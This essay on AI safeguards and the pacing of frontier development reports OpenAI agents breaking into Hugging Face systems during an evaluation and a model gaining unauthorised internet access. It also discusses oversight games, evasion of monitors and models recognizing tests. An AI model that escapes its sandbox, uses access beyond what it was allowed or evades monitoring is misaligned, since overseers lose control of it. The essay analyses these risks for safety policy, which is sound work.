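In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for stronger safeguards. The company tightened its sandboxes (isolated computing environments), network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. It also began to rewrite its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

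About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During this pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI says it is working toward this standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

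OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the arrangements that followed. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, uses its strongest models to test the containment continually, and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

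The company added many of these safeguards only after it had needed them. The August measures covered network access but did not prevent a second incident in September, when a model reached the internet. Perhaps engineers had not finished installing the new controls, or had closed the route used in the first incident but left others open. Better monitoring may also have caught something that would have gone unnoticed in the spring, in which case the second incident is partly a sign of improvement.

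Adding safeguards afterward can work only if the failure is survivable, as both incidents were. A lineage of animals can tolerate a small rise in cancer while selection favors a better defense, and OpenAI had time to stop, investigate and rebuild. This approach would not help with a failure that prevented people from responding.

### A proposal to tie capability to safeguards

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set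 it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

To place a limit, developers need a measure of capability. OpenAI favors perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, its log-perplexity is

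log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.70, or about 2, which is the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

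Log-perplexity has recently fallen much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's results for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68. Models would cross that range in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about 11 months at the old one. The new rate is based on less than a year of models and could easily be off, but even at half that rate there would be only about three months to prepare safeguards for whatever abilities appear.

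On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the figure by choosing different training material or a different test format. And a limit on loss would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger.

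The figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduced from Kaplan's article illustrate the first objection. The capability index combines results on many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, on a smaller scale, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In Nunney's formula for cancer risk, a limit on body mass alone would fail similarly, because risk also rises with lifespan, and with a much higher power of lifespan than of body mass.

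Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,400, the one that divides it into 1,400 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while the one that uses 2,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70 and looks far more capable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and each currently tests on its own code.

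Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that even a simple perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development. They add that a developer could game the limit, for example with a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably score badly on ordinary text.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems better, because the ability to evade monitoring directly affects whether a safeguard still works. But a combination is harder to turn into a rule, because developers can argue about how to weigh its parts. Someone outside the company also needs to check the figures. Anthropic commits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier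 labs* to giving independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

### Whether oversight keeps pace

The order would matter less if people could supervise stronger models as easily as weaker ones. The most direct attempt to measure this is *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker model that supervises and a stronger one that tries to get past it, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. They fitted curves relating general ability to performance in four games: Mafia (a hidden-role game), a debate, a search for flaws deliberately hidden in code, and a war game.

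The team then used these curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the calculated success rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in the war game. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%. Success rates fell further when the supervised models were stronger.

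Dividing a large gap into small steps helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose that the rules of a game give the supervisor an advantage worth 500 points, and that its chance of success across a gap of g points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((g − 500)/400))

| Steps across a 400-point gap | Gap at each step | Success at one step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 64% | 64% |
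| 2 | 200 | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 133 | 89% | 71% |
| 4 | 100 | 91% | 68% |

In this invented example, the best plan still fails 28% of the time. Raising the supervisor's advantage from 500 to 900 points would cut the failure rate to about 3.5%. Growing in small steps is therefore a poor substitute for better safeguards, although it makes good safeguards more effective.

The games are much simpler than supervising a model at work, and the nested success rates come from fitted curves because nobody ran the whole chain. They also assume that the stronger model is trying to win. So the percentages are not reliable estimates of the odds of controlling a real system. The decline in success as the capability gap widens is more likely to carry over to one, because it appeared in four quite different tasks.

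Evidence on monitoring from 2025 is more encouraging. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor in this way, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not materially changed that. A weak monitor also did better with more computing time. But in his November 2026 proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki expects "further degradation" in the main methods of checking a model's alignment, and expects more models to recognize when they are being tested. If he is right, a safeguard that worked in 2025 has to be tested again for each new model.

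### What carries over from elephants

The strongest parallel is arithmetical. The number of AI agents corresponds to the number of cells, and the length of their tasks corresponds to lifespan. The number of safeguards that must fail before harm results corresponds to the number of driver mutations a cell needs to become cancerous. A company that runs a thousand times as many agents with the same error rate should expect about a thousand times as many errors. A safeguard that was adequate for a small trial can therefore become inadequate in a larger deployment, even if the model has not changed.

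Extra layers offset such growth very efficiently when they fail independently. If each of three safeguards misses 1% of dangerous actions, all three together miss one in a million. But if a shared flaw defeats all of them in 0.1% of cases, they miss about one in a thousand, and most of the benefit is lost. A TP53 duplicate that works only through the original gene has the same weakness. Three monitors built from the same underlying model may also share flaws, and so provide protection closer to that of one safeguard than of three independent ones.

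Defenses can also arise for reasons unrelated to the risk they later reduce, as the early tumor-suppressor duplications in small animals may have done. Companies isolate their networks, restrict permissions and keep activity logs to protect themselves from ordinary hackers, and the same measures help contain an AI agent. Because companies already pay for these measures, some protection can be in place before AI becomes more capable. But a defense can exist without working. Elephants' LIF6 gene probably did nothing for millions of years, until p53 could switch it on, and a stop button that engineers have never tried on a running system might not work when it is needed.

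The drawbacks of tumor suppression apply in part to AI safeguards. Mice with permanently active p53 aged early, but mice with an extra copy of p53 that acted only after DNA damage did not. Likewise, a safeguard that interrupts a model only when it detects trouble should have fewer drawbacks than one that limits everything the model does, and developers are more likely to keep it. This works only if detection is reliable, and Pachocki expects detection to get harder.

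### Where the comparison fails

Evolution has no foresight, so selection could not prepare a small proboscidean for the cancers of a four-ton descendant, but developers can imagine a failure and test for it before they scale up a system. The possibility that many animal defenses arose along with size is therefore little guide to what engineers ought to do.

Foresight has limits, though. Pachocki expects new abilities but writes that he doesn't know what they will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. A model that recognizes a test might also behave better during it than afterward. Developers can prepare for kinds of failure they have thought of, which evolution could not do, but full protection in advance would require more.

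Errors in evolution also cause deaths, and sometimes extinctions. But when a lineage's body size increases gradually, each step causes only a few more deaths from cancer. Most AI failures may similarly do limited damage and leave time for repair. The failures that worry people most, such as a permanent loss of control, would leave no unaffected societies to start again.

Suppose that each large jump in size without adequate cancer defenses carries a 10% chance of ending a lineage. If 1,000 lineages each make ten jumps, about 350 survive, and a biologist who studied only living animals would find hundreds of successful giants. Yet any one lineage had only a 35% chance of surviving, and civilization is closer to a single lineage than to the whole group. Competing AI developers do not provide many independent attempts either, because they share methods, suppliers and often staff, and one company's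 failure could harm everyone.

The low cancer rates of lineages whose body size changed quickly don't support scaling AI quickly. The zoo records cover only surviving lineages, and some of those that changed quickly may have been shrinking. Even a lineage that grew fast by evolutionary standards had thousands of generations for selection to act, whereas at the recent rate AI developers could pass through Pachocki's expected range in weeks.

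Dog breeding is a closer parallel to deliberate AI scaling than natural evolution is, because breeders increased dogs' size faster than their defenses against cancer improved. Large breeds persist despite their cancers because people feed and protect them. If a civilization scaled AI faster than its safeguards, nobody outside it could protect it in the same way.

### Which safeguards can come first

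The best case for putting safeguards first is that some failures may be irreversible and capabilities can increase quickly. If a failure could prevent its own repair, safeguards added after evidence of harm may come too late. If a range of new abilities can appear in seven weeks, a company that starts designing protection when it sees them will probably finish late. OpenAI's two incidents within a few months show how hard it is to repair containment while research continues. Engineers can also put much of the protection in place before they know in detail what the next model will be able to do, for example by cutting a training system off from the internet, testing an emergency stop and letting outside evaluators in.

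The case for developing safeguards alongside AI is that some cannot exist earlier. Researchers can't confirm that a monitor detects a new form of deception until some model is capable of it, and a method tuned to weak models may give false confidence about strong ones. Rodents suggest something similar, since the small, long-lived naked mole-rat and the much larger capybara have different cancer defenses. According to CyberInsider, OpenAI says it aims to develop AI at a pace that lets security keep up with capability. Small steps between models would help, because engineers would use each safeguard on a system only slightly stronger than the one they tested it on.

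These arguments apply largely to different safeguards, so developers need not choose one order for everything. Containment, emergency stops, restricted access and outside inspection should be working before training begins. Monitors and tests of a model's behavior have to develop with the models, but a company can still refuse to take the next step until they work on the current model. This is in effect the rule Altman and Brockman propose, and it is sound if the limits rest on more than perplexity and someone independent can enforce them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a related principle from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If that happened, each model could be the main builder of its successor, and people would have the least time to develop safeguards between steps.

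Adding safeguards afterward is reasonable only for failures that are small, visible and reversible. Every developer will have some of those, and learning from them is ordinary engineering. But a company cannot always predict whether a failure will be of that kind. At OpenAI, the relevant controls were still incomplete or inadequate a month after the first warning.
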